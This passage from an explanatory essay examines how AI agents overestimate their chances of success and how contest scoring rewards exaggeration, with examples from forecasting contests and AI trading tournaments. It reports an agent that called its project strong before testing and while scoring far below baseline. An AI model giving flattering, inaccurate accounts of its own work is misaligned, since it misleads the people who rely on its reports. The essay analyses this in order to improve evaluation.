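| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% |

All three models severely overestimated their success. A manager who gave the work to the most confident model would have chosen Gemini, which succeeded least often. Confidence was only slightly better for telling a single model's working solutions from its failed ones. Given one of each, GPT-5.2-Codex gave the working solution the higher estimate only 58% of the time, and Gemini 51%.

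Claude's doubts during the work were no more useful. Three-quarters of the way through a task, the average estimate of its chance of success had fallen to 17%, below its true success rate. But the estimate had fallen further for tasks that succeeded (by 46 percentage points) than for those that failed (by 38). Telling the reviewing copy of Claude to look for bugs helped more. With that instruction, the copy gave 45% of failed solutions an estimate of 70% or more, down from 72%.

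Agents also overrate their work on longer projects. In one machine-learning project from *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent said its system was in a strong state when it was scoring about 17, against 3,395 for the existing method. It made its optimistic remarks after changing the code or starting a new job, before it had tested anything.

### Why forecasting contests reward exaggeration

Forecasting contests usually use a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. But if there is a prize for first place, they can often improve their chance of winning it by reporting different probabilities.

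Suppose that an event has a 70% chance of happening, and that the contest uses the Brier score, so each forecaster's penalty is the squared error of the forecast. An honest forecaster who says 70% expects a penalty of

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

A forecaster who says 100% expects

0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 100% is clearly worse than a forecast of 70%. Yet if everyone else says 70%, the forecaster who says 100% beats them all whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. With 19 honest rivals splitting the remaining 30%, each rival has less than a 2% chance of coming first.

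A forecaster might enter 100% as a gamble or because she is certain. The organizer sees the same entry in both cases. In the first, the contest's incentives led her to exaggerate, and in the second, the contest selected an overconfident forecaster.

Adding questions reduces the advantage of exaggerating, but mostly when the exaggeration is extreme. The table shows the exaggerator's chance of beating all rivals outright, assuming that the questions are independent, each has a true probability of 70%, and the rivals always forecast 70%.

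| Number of questions | Always says 100% | Always says 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 17% | 53% |
| 10 | 15% | 38% |
| 20 | 4% | 24% |
| 50 | 1% | 22% |

Against 19 honest rivals, an equal chance of winning would be 5%. A forecaster who mildly exaggerates still has a chance of more than 20% after 50 questions. In a real contest, honest forecasters would disagree with one another, so the best of them would be harder to beat.

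In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007), Lichtendahl and Winkler show that a forecaster who wants to beat another should usually move her forecasts towards 0 or 1. Well-calibrated forecasters can therefore look overconfident. A reader who knows that they are competing can correct for the exaggeration and recover sound probabilities. Lichtendahl and Winkler also propose joint scoring rules, which give forecasters a reason to cooperate and make honest reporting the best strategy again.

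Some contestants choose their forecasts to improve their chance of a high rank. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, quote Andrew Landgraf, whose statistical model won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. He modelled both the games and his rivals' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. Recruiters use Kaggle's rankings to find people to hire.

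Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can always make honest forecasting strictly the best strategy if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. They therefore add a lottery in which a better score raises a forecaster's chance of the prize. With two forecasters and one question, each one's chance is one half plus half the amount by which the other's penalty exceeds their own. In the example, the certain forecaster has a 54.5% chance of the prize if the event happens and a 24.5% chance if it doesn't. Overall she wins 45.5% of the time instead of 70%, and she would do better by telling the truth.

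Under the lottery, the honest forecaster in this example still loses almost half the time. For contests with many independent questions, Witkowski and colleagues suggest holding a separate lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. In the example, the honest forecaster would win about 82% of contests with 101 questions, and her chance of winning would approach 100% as the number of questions grew. This method is guaranteed to give forecasters a reason to be honest only if learning the answer to one question would not change their view of another. Questions about the same election would fail that condition.

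### Choosing without rewarding hidden risk

The simplest protection against luck is to run each system many times. In Wang's replays, two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart. At that level of luck, a model that is truly 3 points better than another would win a comparison of single runs about 68% of the time and of ten-run averages about 93% of the time. But all ten runs take place in the same market. A model that always bets on rising prices will look good in every run of a rising market, so a buyer also needs results from different markets.

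Longer records help distinguish skill from luck. The skilled trader in the earlier example, who won 22% of 17-day contests, would win 45% of year-long contests, while the unskilled trader with double the risk would still win only 29%. She would need about four years before her record clearly ruled out luck, and developers replace their models much sooner than that.

Testing a model on past markets gives a longer record, but the model may have learned what happened in them during training. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual shares had moved during parts of 2022, and its answers correlated at 0.69 with the real movements. For dates after its training, the correlation was 0.25, which could be due to chance. Scores also depend on how the test days are chosen. EconoTimes' *Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show* reports that testing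 agents on randomly chosen days gave clearly higher scores than a private test in 26 of 28 runs. Testing them in date order gave more realistic scores.

A buyer can also adjust returns for risk. Elm Wealth's results show what difference this makes, because the company had the models read a book on bet sizing, written by its own staff, and then play again. The table compares its most capable versions of three models, and the standard version of Grok, before and after:

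| Model | Daily risk (standard deviation) | Average final wealth, from $1 million | Daily Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 19.5% → 4.8% | $3.3 million → $1.4 million | 0.50 → 0.47 |
| ChatGPT | 27.0% → 4.1% | $2.8 million → $1.2 million | 0.34 → 0.32 |
| Grok | 34.8% → 6.3% | $1.0 million → $1.1 million | 0.12 → 0.14 |
| Gemini | 53.3% → 9.9% | $0.5 million → $1.3 million | 0.16 → 0.22 |

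The book changed how much the models bet far more than how well they read the news. A contest won by whoever made the most money would have favoured the versions of Claude and ChatGPT that took four to seven times as much risk. Both versions had similar Sharpe ratios, so ranking by that measure removes most of the reward for the extra risk but does not penalise it. Before reading the book, Gemini had a positive Sharpe ratio and still lost almost half its money, because its bets were so large that its losses outweighed its gains when compounded. A buyer should therefore set a limit on losses as well. Ten games over the same 15 days are too few to estimate any of these ratios well.

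An organizer of a contest between AI systems can give every contestant the same level of risk, which would remove the overconfident contestant's advantage in Goel and Thakor's model. A fixed cap on borrowing isn't enough, because a position with five times leverage is much riskier in a volatile coin than in a less volatile one. The cap has to fall as prices become more volatile. Simple controls like this do change how agents trade. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% of its money in cash in uncertain markets, its share in stocks fell by 30 percentage points. Barton and colleagues estimate that automatically closing every bet after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39% per bet, mostly by preventing the worst losses, though the agents would still have lost money overall.

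Penalties for confident errors apply to stated beliefs rather than bets. On tests of factual knowledge, they can change which system ranks first. Agents' predictions of their own success could be penalized in the same way. If GPT-5.2-Codex had predicted a 73% chance of success on every programming task, its average squared error would have been 0.37. Predicting 35% every time would have reduced it to 0.23. Kaddour and colleagues found that an ordinary statistical correction removed nearly all of this model's miscalibration and worked better than the search for bugs. A buyer with past results can therefore correct for a steady bias even if the developer doesn't. But the penalty has to count towards each system's own score or pay. If the whole contract goes to whichever system has the lowest penalty on a few dozen tasks, developers again have a reason to submit one that exaggerates.
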